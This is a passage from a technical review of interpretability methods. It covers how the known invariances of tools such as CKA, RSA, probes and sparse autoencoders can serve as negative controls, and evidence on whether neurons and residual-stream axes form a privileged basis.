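# Using the Known Invariances of Interpretability Tools as Controls

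## What an invariance is and how it becomes a control

Interpretability tools describe what happens inside a trained neural network. Most of them take activations, the numbers that the network's neurons produce while it processes an input, and turn them into something a person can read, such as a score for how similar two layers are, a grouping of inputs, or a list of neurons that respond to some concept. A single layer can have thousands of neurons, and there is no known correct answer to check the result against, so it is often hard to tell whether a result reflects the network, an artefact of the tool, or a bug in the code.

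A measurement is *invariant* to a transformation if applying the transformation to its input leaves its value unchanged. Many tools are provably invariant to certain transformations. Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors, does not depend on their lengths. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a popular score for the similarity of two layers, does not change when the axes used to represent the activations are rotated. A procedure is *equivariant* if transforming its input transforms its output in the corresponding way. For example, rotating a cloud of points by 30 degrees also rotates its longest axis by 30 degrees.

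Each of these facts is also a prediction about an experiment. If we rotate the activations and recompute CKA, the value must not change. A *predicted null* is a result for which theory predicts no change or no effect if the tool and the claim are sound. It serves the same purpose as a negative control in a laboratory, where the experimenter runs the assay on a sample that contains none of the substance. The check takes little effort, and it works even when nobody knows the right answer for the network.

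### The transformations

Write the activations of one layer as a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. This table is the *representation matrix*. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, list the main groups of transformations under which researchers treat two such tables as equivalent. With anisotropic scaling and row shuffling added, the vocabulary is this:

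- A *shift* adds the same vector to every row. Distances between rows stay the same, but angles measured from the origin generally do not.
- *Isotropic scaling* multiplies every coordinate by the same positive number. Angles stay the same and all distances grow or shrink by one factor.
- *Anisotropic scaling* multiplies different coordinates by different numbers. In general neither distances nor angles survive.
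- A *neuron permutation* reorders the columns.
- A *rotation*, or orthogonal transformation, is a change of coordinates that keeps all lengths and angles. In symbols, the matrix X becomes XQ, where QᵀQ is the identity. Reflections count as rotations here, and so do neuron permutations and flips of a column's sign.
- An *invertible linear map* is any linear change of coordinates that one can undo, including stretches and shears.
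- *Row shuffling* reorders the inputs of one representation matrix, so that its rows no longer match those of another matrix or its labels.

By the singular value decomposition, every invertible linear map is a rotation, then an anisotropic scaling, then another rotation. So a tool that is invariant to both rotation and anisotropic scaling is invariant to every invertible linear map. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point this out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, the paper that brought CKA to neural networks.

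Neuron permutation and row shuffling have opposite uses, but they are easy to confuse because both can be described as "shuffling the matrix". Take a table whose rows are photographs and whose columns are neurons. Swapping two columns changes only the order in which the neurons are listed, which is arbitrary, so hardly any tool's output should change. Swapping two rows, while leaving a second network's table as it was, pairs one network's response to a dog with the other network's response to a truck. Shuffling all the rows this way destroys any correspondence between the networks, so a similarity score should drop. An analyst who permutes columns when they meant to shuffle rows will get exactly the original result, and may conclude that it was an artefact.

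A two-dimensional example shows how much the choice of transformation matters. Let u = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1). Their cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the lengths, 1/(1 × √2) ≈ 0.71, so the angle between them is 45 degrees.

Rotating u = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1) by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (−1, 1). The dot product is still 1 and the lengths are still 1 and √2, so the cosine is still 0.71. Stretching the second axis of the original pair by 3 leaves u unchanged but moves v to (1, 3), and the cosine falls to 1/√10 = 0.32. Adding (5, 5) to both original vectors gives (6, 5) and (6, 6), and the cosine rises to 66/(√61 × √72) = 0.996, close to the maximum of 1. The Euclidean distance between the original vectors is 1. It stays 1 after the rotation and the shift, but becomes 3 after the stretch. Neither measure is better in general, but a person who reports a cosine of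 0.996 as evidence that two things are alike has to say where the origin is, which is unnecessary when reporting a distance.

### What each tool ignores

The table below shows the results of the same exercise for the common tools. "Yes" means that the output named in the left-hand column stays the same. The row-shuffling column refers to reordering the rows of one matrix while leaving any second matrix, or the labels, in place.

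| Tool and output | Shift | Isotropic scaling | Neuron permutation | Rotation | Anisotropic scaling | Invertible linear map | Row shuffling | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means: which inputs share a cluster | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | Uses only Euclidean distances; a common factor does not change which centre is nearest |
| Linkage clustering on Euclidean distances: shape of the tree | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | Same order of distances, same merges; scaling does change merge heights, so a cut at a fixed height moves |
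| PCA: share of variance per component | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | Centring removes the shift; rotation keeps the covariance eigenvalues and turns the component directions |
| Cosine similarity of two rows | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes, within one matrix | Depends on the angle at the origin, and a shift moves the origin |
| RSA with Euclidean distances | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | Correlates two tables of distances, and correlation removes a common factor |
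| RSA with 1 minus Pearson correlation | only if columns are centred | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | Pearson correlation subtracts each row's mean over neurons, which depends on the axes |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | Finds the best rotation and nothing else; centring and normalising first adds shift and scaling |
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | Searches all linear combinations of neurons, and an invertible map leaves that set unchanged |
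| SVCCA | yes | yes | yes | yes | only if the same subspace is kept | only if the same subspace is kept | no | Stretching changes which directions have low variance and drop out |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | Uses inner products between centred rows, divided by their overall size |
| Linear probe without penalty: predictions | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | The probe's weights absorb the inverse map |
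| Linear probe with squared (L2) penalty | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | Rotation keeps the length of the weight vector; scaling changes the cost of the same prediction |
| Linear probe with absolute-value (L1) penalty | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | The sum of absolute weights depends on the axes |
| Single-neuron score: correlation with a label | yes | yes | yes, scores move with their neurons | no | yes, for positive factors | no | no | Correlation standardises each neuron separately; rotation mixes neurons |
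| Sparse autoencoder with L1 penalty: lowest reachable loss | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | The encoder and decoder can turn with the data; scaling changes the balance of error and penalty |

Both k-means and linkage clustering group inputs, the first around a fixed number of centres and the second by repeatedly merging the closest groups. PCA, principal component analysis, finds the directions in which the data vary most. RSA, representational similarity analysis, computes how dissimilar each pair of inputs is in each of two networks, then correlates the two lists of dissimilarities. Procrustes distance is the difference that remains between two matrices after the best rotation of one onto the other. CCA, canonical correlation analysis, finds combinations of neurons in one layer that correlate as strongly as possible with combinations in another, and SVCCA does the same after dropping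 low-variance directions. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a property from activations, with a penalty that keeps its weights small. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to reconstruct activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary of directions.

The rows for CCA, SVCCA, CKA and Procrustes follow the tables in Klabunde and colleagues and Kornblith and colleagues. The clustering, PCA and cosine rows follow from what each transformation does to distances and angles. Most entries can be checked in a line or two. For centred matrices X and Y, linear CKA is ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Replacing X with XQ, where Q is a rotation, leaves the numerator and denominator unchanged because rotation preserves sums of squares. Replacing X with 3X multiplies both by 9, so the ratio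 stays the same. For CCA, replacing X with XA, where A is invertible, leaves the highest reachable correlation unchanged, because the combination A⁻¹w of the new neurons gives the same column of numbers as the combination w of the old ones.

The two RSA rows show that RSA's invariances depend on the similarity function, as Klabunde and colleagues note. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) computes dissimilarity as one minus the Pearson correlation and describes RSA as invariant to orthogonal transformations, which is not exactly true for that choice. For example, the activation rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a Pearson correlation of −0.5. A rotation can take them to (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (1, 1, −2)/√6, which are also perpendicular unit vectors but have a correlation of 0. Centring the columns first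 does not fix this, because the discrepancy comes from the mean of each row. The discrepancy will often be small in a layer with thousands of neurons, where the row mean is one direction among thousands, but a check with a tight tolerance would still detect it.

Published tables of invariances should also be tested. PWCCA is a variant of CCA that weights each correlation by how strongly the corresponding combination overlaps with the original neurons. Both tables correctly list it as not invariant to rotation, because the weight adds up absolute values neuron by neuron. The survey's table also lists it as not invariant to neuron permutation. But the weight is a sum over all neurons, and their order doesn't change the sum, so by the survey's own formula PWCCA should pass a permutation test, which takes a few seconds to run.

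Preprocessing counts as part of the tool. PCA is invariant to rotation on raw activations, but not on columns divided by their standard deviations, because standardising and then rotating gives a different matrix from rotating and then standardising. The SAE row also assumes that the encoder and decoder are transformed along with the activations. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, shows that this preserves the SAE's feature activations and reconstruction loss. An SAE left unchanged while the activations are rotated will stop working correctly. If an SAE is trained from scratch on rotated data, an equally good solution exists, but training may not reach it because common training algorithms update each coordinate separately.

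### Rewrites that leave a network's function alone

So far the transformations have acted on a table of numbers. Applying them to the network itself, when possible, allows a stronger test. A *function-preserving transformation* rewrites a network's weights in a way that changes its internal coordinates but none of its outputs. The architecture determines which of these transformations exist.

Neuron permutation is nearly always available. It reorders the neurons of a hidden layer and reorders the incoming weights of the next layer to match. Networks with the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, also permit rescaling. Suppose a neuron contributes 2 × ReLU(3x + 1) to the output. Multiplying its incoming weight and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 gives 0.2 × ReLU(30x + 10). Both expressions equal 8 at x = 1, and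 they agree at every other x too. But the rewritten neuron's average activation is ten times larger, so it would appear ten times as important in a ranking of neurons by average activation.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which linear maps applied before each activation function have the same effect as some invertible map applied after it. For ReLU, these are the permutations combined with positive rescalings. For the sigmoid, they are only the permutations. Without an activation function, every invertible map qualifies. A ReLU network can therefore be rewritten by multiplying a layer's weights and biases by a permitted map A and the next layer's weights by the inverse of A.

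Rotation is not on the ReLU list because rotating a vector before ReLU and rotating it back afterwards can change the result. ReLU alone turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back returns (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The results differ because ReLU treats the coordinate axes differently from all other directions. A set of axes that the architecture or the training procedure singles out in this way is a *privileged basis*.

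Godfrey and colleagues tested the theory on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a collection of labelled photographs. They applied either a random permitted map or a random rotation just before one layer's ReLU, froze everything up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. In principle, the later layers could exactly undo a permitted map but not a rotation, and accuracy fell much less with the permitted maps. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) describes a similar experiment on the first layer of such a network, in which retraining could not undo the rotation and accuracy fell significantly.

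In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, the vectors passed between layers can be rotated without changing the model's output. A transformer passes a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) from layer to layer, and each layer adds its output to this vector, called the *residual stream*. Each layer applies one matrix to the stream before its nonlinear operations and another matrix after them to produce its output. The first matrix can therefore be adjusted to undo a rotation of the stream, and the second to apply the same rotation to the layer's output.

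The obstacle is the normalisation step at the entrance to each layer. Many language models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. The division is harmless, since rotation does not change a vector's length. The gains are tied to the axes. But multiplying coordinates by fixed numbers is itself a linear operation, so one can move it into the next weight matrix, as Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues do in *QuaRot* (2024). Their recipe has three steps:

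1. Fold the gains into the matrices that follow: W becomes diag(α)W, where diag(α) is the matrix with the gains on its diagonal.
2. Multiply every matrix that takes its input from the stream by Qᵀ, so that the key matrix, for example, becomes Qᵀdiag(α)W.
3. Multiply every matrix that adds to the stream by Q on the output side.

The stream X is now XQ. When a layer multiplies XQ by Qᵀdiag(α)W, QQᵀ cancels, so its internal computation is unchanged. The layer then outputs YQ instead of Y, and adding this to the stream gives XQ + YQ = (X + Y)Q. Because of this addition, the token embeddings, all layers and the output head must also share the same Q, as *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisers, emphasises. Additive biases on the output side must be multiplied by Q too. When Sweeney deliberately left them untransformed in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the logits (the raw scores for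 each possible next token) changed by 10.1.

Sweeney proves that if the gains stay where they are, and every pair of coordinates has different gains in at least one layer, RMSNorm permits only signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and can flip their signs. In five public checkpoints he examined, no pair had equal gains in every layer.

LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, a step removed in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which introduced RMSNorm. Flipping the sign of one coordinate changes the average, so with gains in place LayerNorm permits only permutations and flipping all signs together. Even with the gains folded away, the rotation must leave the all-ones direction fixed, because the subtraction removes that direction. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, generates such rotations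 by randomly rotating only the dimensions orthogonal to it. These rotations also preserve every row's mean, so Pearson-based RSA is exactly invariant to them. The compression method SliceGPT avoids the restriction by rewriting a LayerNorm model in RMSNorm form, moving the centring step into neighbouring matrices, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

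Attention weights can also be rewritten without changing what the model computes. An attention head determines how much one token draws on another by taking the dot product of a query vector and a key vector, each the product of the stream and a weight matrix. Multiplying the query weights by c and the key weights by 1/c leaves the dot product unchanged. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) describes this reciprocal scaling and two similar ones, between the value and output matrices of a head and between the "up" and "down" matrices of the SwiGLU feed-forward block used in Llama-style models. Two common design choices limit how the query and key weights can be rewritten. Rotary position embedding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, rules out most mixing of their coordinates but still allows scaling by a single number. Where several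 query heads share one key head, they must all use the same c.

Engineers already rewrite networks in these ways to make them more efficient to run. Language models tend to have a few coordinates with enormous activations, which are hard to store at low precision. QuaRot rotates the residual stream with a matrix that spreads each coordinate over all the others. This removes the outliers without changing the output, and the model can then run in 4-bit arithmetic with little loss. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, Ashkboos and colleagues report that perplexity on the WikiText-2 test rises by at most 0.47 and that the model keeps 99% of its original accuracy on tasks without examples in the prompt. An interpretability claim that a model has outlier coordinates therefore describes one way of writing the model down, since a rotation gives a model with identical behaviour and no outlier coordinates.

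### Three kinds of check

These facts support three different experiments, and it pays to keep them apart, because a failure means something different in each.

A *tool check* applies a change that the tool provably ignores and tests whether the output stays the same. It can be run on a saved representation matrix, without rewriting the network. For example, one can rotate the matrix and recompute its linear CKA with a second matrix. If the score changes by more than rounding error, the cause is the code, a preprocessing step such as standardisation, uncontrolled randomness, or a mistaken belief that the tool has this invariance. Such a change is not evidence about the network. When a check passes, the changes can be very small. For two scores that Karasan built from inner products between activations, the largest changes under rotations and their LayerNorm counterparts in five language models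 were 5.4 × 10⁻⁸ and 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

A *rewrite check* changes a network's weights without changing its function, and any claim about the function must still hold after the change. According to Karasan, a statistic read as a property of what the model computes must take the same value in every version of the model that computes the same thing. The rewrite is a controlled intervention because the input and output stay fixed, so any change in the statistic must come from the coordinates.

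Whether a rewrite of the weights falsifies a claim depends on how the claim is worded. "Coordinate 17 is among the ten most important" is about a particular set of weights, so a rewrite that moves coordinate 17 to position 203 and reverses its sign makes the claim false as worded. Sweeney ran this audit on a standard attribution method (gradient times activation) in four language models. After a signed permutation of the residual stream, the logits agreed to within 2.05 × 10⁻⁵, but the new lists of the ten highest-ranked coordinates shared no members with the originals. Mapping the indices back restored all ten. So the method was equivariant and its output was sound, although the coordinate numbers were arbitrary.

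One fair objection to rewrite checks is that nobody trained the rewritten network. Training might settle on meaningful coordinates, and a measurement might be informative because it uses them. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that a privileged basis emerges in the residual stream even though the architecture does not impose one, and attributes this to the Adam optimiser. A failed rewrite check therefore proves that the function alone does not determine the measurement, but the measurement may still be informative about the network as trained. Anyone who wants to keep using it can say which coordinates they rely on and why.

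Kim answers the stronger complaint, that the rewrites are artificial, by pointing out that ordinary public checkpoints already differ in how they divide scale between paired matrices. In the eight checkpoints he examined, balancing the pairs requires scaling factors between 0.837 and 1.077. Compression pipelines also often rewrite a model before anyone measures it.

A *destruction check* removes the structure that the claim is about, and the effect must then vanish. Row shuffling is the usual way to do this for claims that relate two networks, or a network and a set of labels. Sweeney matched coordinates between separately trained language models by correlating their activations, allowing a match to be positive or negative. When he permuted the token rows of the activations, so that no real correspondence was left, the fraction of negative matches was 0.497 ± 0.008. Chance alone therefore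 makes about half of the matches negative, so finding that fraction in the real data would not show that half of the coordinates flipped sign between the two models.

The example also shows that "vanish" means falling to chance level, which may not be zero. A probe's accuracy on two equally common classes falls to 50%, and some similarity scores stay high for pure noise when there are few inputs. The unshuffled score should therefore be compared with the distribution of scores after many shuffles.

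The shuffle also has to disrupt the right structure. Karasan compares two candidate shuffles for destroying correlations between neurons within one matrix. Reordering whole rows leaves the covariances unchanged, because every row keeps its contents. Shuffling each column separately breaks the correlations and keeps each neuron's set of values, but the shuffled reference then depends on the choice of axes, so it can fail a rewrite check that the original measurement passes.

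### What an invariant tool cannot support

An invariance also limits the claims a measure can support. Klabunde and colleagues point out that a measure cannot distinguish representations that are equivalent under the transformations it ignores. For example, if one neuron responds only to dogs and another only to cats, rotating the pair by 45 degrees produces one neuron that responds equally to both animals and another that responds positively to dogs and negatively to cats. Linear CKA between the two versions is still exactly 1. Even a perfect CKA score therefore cannot support the claim that two networks have the same individual neurons, and neither can Procrustes distance or CCA. That claim requires a measure that is sensitive to rotation, such as a one-to-one matching of neurons or the soft matching score that Wu and colleagues include in their comparison for this purpose.

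Autoencoders are a less obvious example. A linear autoencoder whose decoder W has orthonormal columns reconstructs an activation h as WWᵀh. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) notes that replacing W with WQ, for any rotation Q of the internal code, gives WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ, so every input gets the same reconstruction from different code entries. A linear probe on the whole code can still recover the same information, but a probe limited to one or two entries may not. Reconstruction error in this linear setting therefore cannot be evidence about individual features. That evidence has to come from something that depends on the code's axes, such as sparsity, the usual candidate.

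More invariance is not always better. A score that returns 7 for every network is invariant to everything, but it can't distinguish one network from another. Klabunde and colleagues argue that a measure should ignore exactly the transformations that leave representations equivalent for the purpose at hand. They mention word embeddings built so that each axis runs between opposites such as "bright" and "dark". Rotating these embeddings would destroy the meaning of their axes, so a measure that ignored rotation would be the wrong one to use. Invariance also doesn't guarantee that a measurement is useful. Kim found a way of balancing weights that makes a pruning method pick the same attention heads in every version of a model, but adds that pruning based on this shared choice can still harm accuracy.

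### Running a check

The experiments that carry this out well have a good deal in common, and their practice reduces to five steps.

1. Write down the prediction before running anything: which number, under which transformation, should do what. For a rewrite check this includes confirming on paper that the architecture permits the rewrite. Kim advises against using approximate symmetries at all, since the small change in function then becomes a rival explanation for everything that follows.

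2. In a rewrite check, verify that the outputs match before looking at the measurement. Karasan required that the model's most likely continuations stay identical and that errors in the log-probabilities stay below 10⁻⁴. Kim records the largest change in any logit and the share of predictions that flip, and discards runs that fail. A run with altered outputs has tested a broken rewrite and says nothing about the tool.

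3. Fix the seeds. k-means starts from random centres, probes start from random weights, and shuffles are random by design. Use the same seed before and after the transformation, then run the tool again with a new seed and no transformation at all. The second run shows how much the number moves on its own, and only a change clearly larger than that needs explaining by the coordinates. Karasan uses both safeguards.

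4. Set a numerical tolerance in advance. Invariances hold exactly in real arithmetic and only approximately in a computer. One way to find a reasonable threshold is to apply a rotation and then its inverse, which should do nothing, and see how large the residue is. Precision settings matter here: Kim switches off a reduced-precision mode of the graphics processors for the output comparison, and even so one test on GPT-2-large flipped 0.0492% of next-token predictions through rounding.

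5. Include a change that should be detected. Otherwise a script that accidentally compares a file with itself will pass every test. Sweeney applied permitted relabellings to seven models, and no logit moved by more than 1.28 × 10⁻⁴. He then flipped signs independently in GPT-2, whose LayerNorm forbids it, and the logits moved by 105.8. For scaling, where there is no sharp line between mild and severe, Kim recommends several strengths, with factors from 0.5 to 2, from 0.25 to 4, and from 0.125 to 10. A conclusion that changes already in the mildest range is in trouble with ordinary checkpoints, while one that changes only in the widest may still be usable if the report of it states the coordinates.

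## Are single neurons more interpretable than random directions?

Interpretability researchers often study a network one neuron at a time and find, say, one that responds to dogs and another that responds to brick walls. This makes sense only if single neurons are more interpretable than other directions in the same space. A *direction* is given by a vector v of length 1, whose dot product with the layer's activations on each input is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. A single neuron is the case where v has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 of these single-neuron directions and infinitely many others.

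Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, claimed that single neurons are no more interpretable than random directions. For a given direction, they found the held-out images whose activations had the largest dot products with it and looked for what those images had in common. In a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a round lower stroke, and the top images for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. They saw the same pattern in AlexNet, an early classifier of photographs. They concluded that the meaning lies in the activation space as a whole and not in individual neurons.

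They judged all this by eye, without a numerical score. The result was also nearly guaranteed. Similar images produce similar activations, so the images with the highest activations along almost any direction will tend to resemble one another. Looking at a few top images also gives little information about how the direction behaves on the rest of the data.

### Counting concepts under rotation

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the visual judgement with a count. They assembled Broden, a collection of images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, most of them pixel by pixel. They then treated each unit of a convolutional network as a detector for every concept in turn:

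1. Record the unit's activation at every position in every image, and find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these values exceed.
2. Enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the labelled image and mark the area above the threshold.
3. For each concept, divide the number of pixels in both the marked area and the labelled area by the number in either. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU).
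4. If the best ratio exceeds 0.04, give the unit that concept as its label.
5. Count the different concepts that the layer's units have received.

The threshold for counting a unit as a detector is low. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels across the dataset, the concept covers 3,000, and they share 200, the ratio is 200/3,800 = 0.053, which is enough to count even though 80% of what the unit marks is something else. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. They also asked people to rate the labels for AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels as descriptions of the units' top image patches, compared with 91% of labels written by people.

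If neurons are no more interpretable than random directions, rotating a layer should change which concepts its coordinates match but leave the total number of matched concepts about the same. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to a 256-unit layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer concepts than the original.

They also rotated the layer gradually, using fractional powers Q^α with α running from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation). Any rotation of a 256-dimensional space splits into rotations of 128 perpendicular planes, each by its own angle, and Q^α multiplies each angle by α. A plane that Q turns by 120 degrees therefore turns by 30 degrees at α = 0.25. The number of concepts fell as α grew, as one would expect if the trained axes are special and each step away from them reduces interpretability.

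In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on objects. The detector count dropped in both. They also compared individual detectors for heads before and after rotation. The top images of a rotated direction looked very consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single neuron. Top images can therefore make a direction look like a better detector than it is, which probably explains much of what Szegedy and colleagues saw.

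To check whether the rotation had damaged the representation, Zhou and colleagues froze an AlexNet up to its last pooling layer, rotated the output of that layer, and retrained the three layers above it from scratch. Accuracy was 50.3% before the experiment. After retraining, it was 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it.

An equally accurate network must exist, because the next layer's weight matrix can undo the rotation. The retraining shows that ordinary training also finds a solution about as good.

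Because accuracy did not change, the drop in the count must come from the change of axes. If accuracy had fallen too, lost information might have explained the drop, as it would after adding noise. But the rotated layer contains all the information in the original, and a classifier can use it equally well. Rotation changes only how that information is divided among coordinates. Accuracy also cannot be used to measure interpretability, since two networks can compute the same function and differ several-fold in the number of concepts their units match.

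The result does not show that every neuron is meaningful. After the rotation, the count was still a fifth of its original value, so random directions do match some concepts. The count also excludes any neuron that detects something absent from Broden, in either basis.

Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each unit's activations during training, can also reduce interpretability while leaving accuracy about the same. When Zhou and colleagues added it to AlexNet, accuracy was 50.5%, against 50.0% without it, but the number of concepts fell significantly. They suspect that the technique lets the axes rotate more easily during training.

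### The part played by the activation function

The permutations and positive rescalings that ReLU permits map axes to axes, and Godfrey and colleagues prove that no other finite set of directions, apart from the axes' negatives, is preserved by all of them. If ReLU makes the axes special, removing it should remove the effect, so they repeated the rotation test on three networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs: a standard ResNet-50, which applies ReLU to the output of each block of layers; a ResNet-50 without that ReLU; and a ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function there.

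The number of interpretable units fell under rotation in the standard network, stayed constant in the modified ResNet-50, and rose in the ConvNeXt. The first two results fit the theory well. However, both networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units in any basis, so their counts had little room to fall. The rise in the ConvNeXt is harder to explain. If its axes were arbitrary, rotation should make no difference on average, so the rise suggests that something about them makes them less interpretable than random directions.

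The AlexNet retraining appears to conflict with *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, where retraining could not undo a rotation, but that experiment went beyond the first layer. The paper took a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy, rotated one layer, froze it, and retrained everything above it, then did the same to the next layer up, and so on. The error grew with depth, by about as much as when the same layers were frozen at random, untrained weights.

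The two experiments applied the rotation at different points. In AlexNet, it came after the activation function and directly before a linear layer, which could absorb it, so the experiment held the available information fixed and tested which axes are readable. In the small network, it came before ReLU, which does not commute with rotations, so the later layers could not undo it. This second experiment showed that the network's function depends on its axes, but that alone does not show that a person can interpret them.

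### Do the same neurons appear in other networks?

Counting concepts requires a list of concepts, but testing whether separately trained networks learn similar neurons needs no labels. CKA and Procrustes distance cannot test this because they ignore rotation. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) therefore introduced a score that ignores the order of the neurons but not rotation. For two layers of equal size, it pairs the neurons one to one to maximize the average correlation within pairs. For layers of different sizes, a neuron can divide its match among several partners, and every neuron in a layer carries equal weight.

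They then rotated one network by Q^α and left the other alone. The score was highest with no rotation and declined gradually as α increased. If the two networks shared only a geometry, with arbitrary axes, the score would not depend on α. The decline appeared in early and late layers, for two ResNet20 networks with different random starting weights, for a ResNet20 and a VGG16 (two different convolutional designs), and for networks trained on different image collections. So some of what individual neurons respond to is shared across networks.

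Part of the decline in correlation may come from losing a similarity in the shape of the distributions, rather than in what the neurons respond to. ReLU gives neurons in both networks a similar lopsided distribution, with no negative values and often many zeros. Rotating one network removes that shape, and two variables with differently shaped distributions cannot correlate perfectly.

*On Privileged and Convergent Bases* finds weaker agreement between neurons using a similar score. Making ResNet20 up to 32 times wider barely changed how well neurons matched between training runs. Except in the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. These findings are compatible with those of Khosla and Williams because the baselines differ. Khosla and Williams compare trained networks with a rotated copy, and find more agreement than arbitrary axes would give.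 *On Privileged and Convergent Bases* compares them with untrained networks, and finds that training does not make the neurons of two networks match better. An analyst can thus expect some neurons to recognisably resemble neurons in another network, but cannot assume that each neuron has a counterpart.

### The residual stream

A transformer's architecture gives much less reason to expect special axes in the residual stream, because one can rotate the stream and adjust the weights without changing any output. Yet *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) starts from the observation that a few coordinates in trained models have much larger values than the rest.

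The rotation test can measure this easily with kurtosis, a statistic that is about 3 for a bell-shaped distribution and grows when a few values are extreme. For example, a vector with one coordinate of 30 and 999 others split as evenly as possible between 1 and −1 has a kurtosis of about 225. A random rotation spreads the large value over all the coordinates, and the kurtosis falls to about 3. If the original axes were arbitrary, the kurtosis would be about 3 before the rotation too.

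The residual stream and the weights can be rotated together without changing the function, and QuaRot does this to remove the outliers. A 2026 forum post on content-based privilege in transformer residual streams wrongly presents the Anthropic finding as showing that such a rotation is impossible. The axes are special in the statistics of their activations, which leaves the question of how those statistics arose when the function does not require them.

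The Anthropic researchers ruled out two possible causes, layer normalisation and the limited precision of computer arithmetic. This left Adam, the optimisation algorithm commonly used to train transformers, as their provisional explanation. Adam keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each parameter and divides the parameter's update by the square root of that average. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, without this division.

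A two-parameter example shows why the division matters. Suppose the gradient is (3, 1). Leaving out the learning rate and the minus sign, which both methods share, SGD's first step is (3, 1). Adam's first step divides each entry by its own size, which gives (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83). SGD's step, rotated back, is still (3, 1). Adam's step is again (1, 1), but rotated back it is (1.41, 0), which points in a different direction than before. SGD is equivariant to rotation and Adam is not, so Adam can single out axes that the architecture leaves arbitrary.

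Caples and Neuhaus took up this hypothesis in a later post, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*. They describe the corresponding experiment on a whole network, in which one rotates the parameter space, trains, and then reverses the rotation. SGD produces the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one. They conclude that Adam causes the privileged basis, which would also explain why the outliers persist across otherwise dissimilar architectures trained with the same optimiser.

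Special axes in one model need not match those in another. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model with 512 residual dimensions. For each pair, he found the rotation R that best maps one model's activations onto the other's. He concluded that R is essentially a uniformly random rotation, so a coordinate in one model has no counterpart in another. Part of his evidence is the distance between R and the identity matrix, which leaves every coordinate in place. The squared distance is 2d − 2 × trace(R), where d is the number of dimensions and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. A random rotation has a trace near zero, so the distance should be about √1,024 = 32, and the measured distances agree with this to within 0.1%.

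But this number hardly distinguishes a random rotation from a random reordering of the same axes. A random reordering leaves one coordinate in place on average, which gives √1,022 = 31.97, also within 0.1% of 32. McCann also found that the eigenvalues of R match those expected of a random rotation, but eigenvalues do not depend on the choice of axes, so they cannot show whether R sends axes to axes. The entries of R can show this, because a reordering has a single 1 in each row, while a random rotation in 512 dimensions has entries of about 1/√512 = 0.04. Until someone compares the entries, we can safely conclude only that equally numbered coordinates in two models do not correspond.

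### Do the signs of residual dimensions carry concepts?

Outliers show that some residual axes are unusual in size, but not whether the axes are also unusually meaningful. *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) presents a method, Bag of Dims, that assumes they are. It reads each residual dimension separately and keeps only its sign. A concept is a set of dimensions whose signs agree among the words that express it. The paper offers this as an alternative to methods such as sparse autoencoders, which learn the directions that carry concepts.

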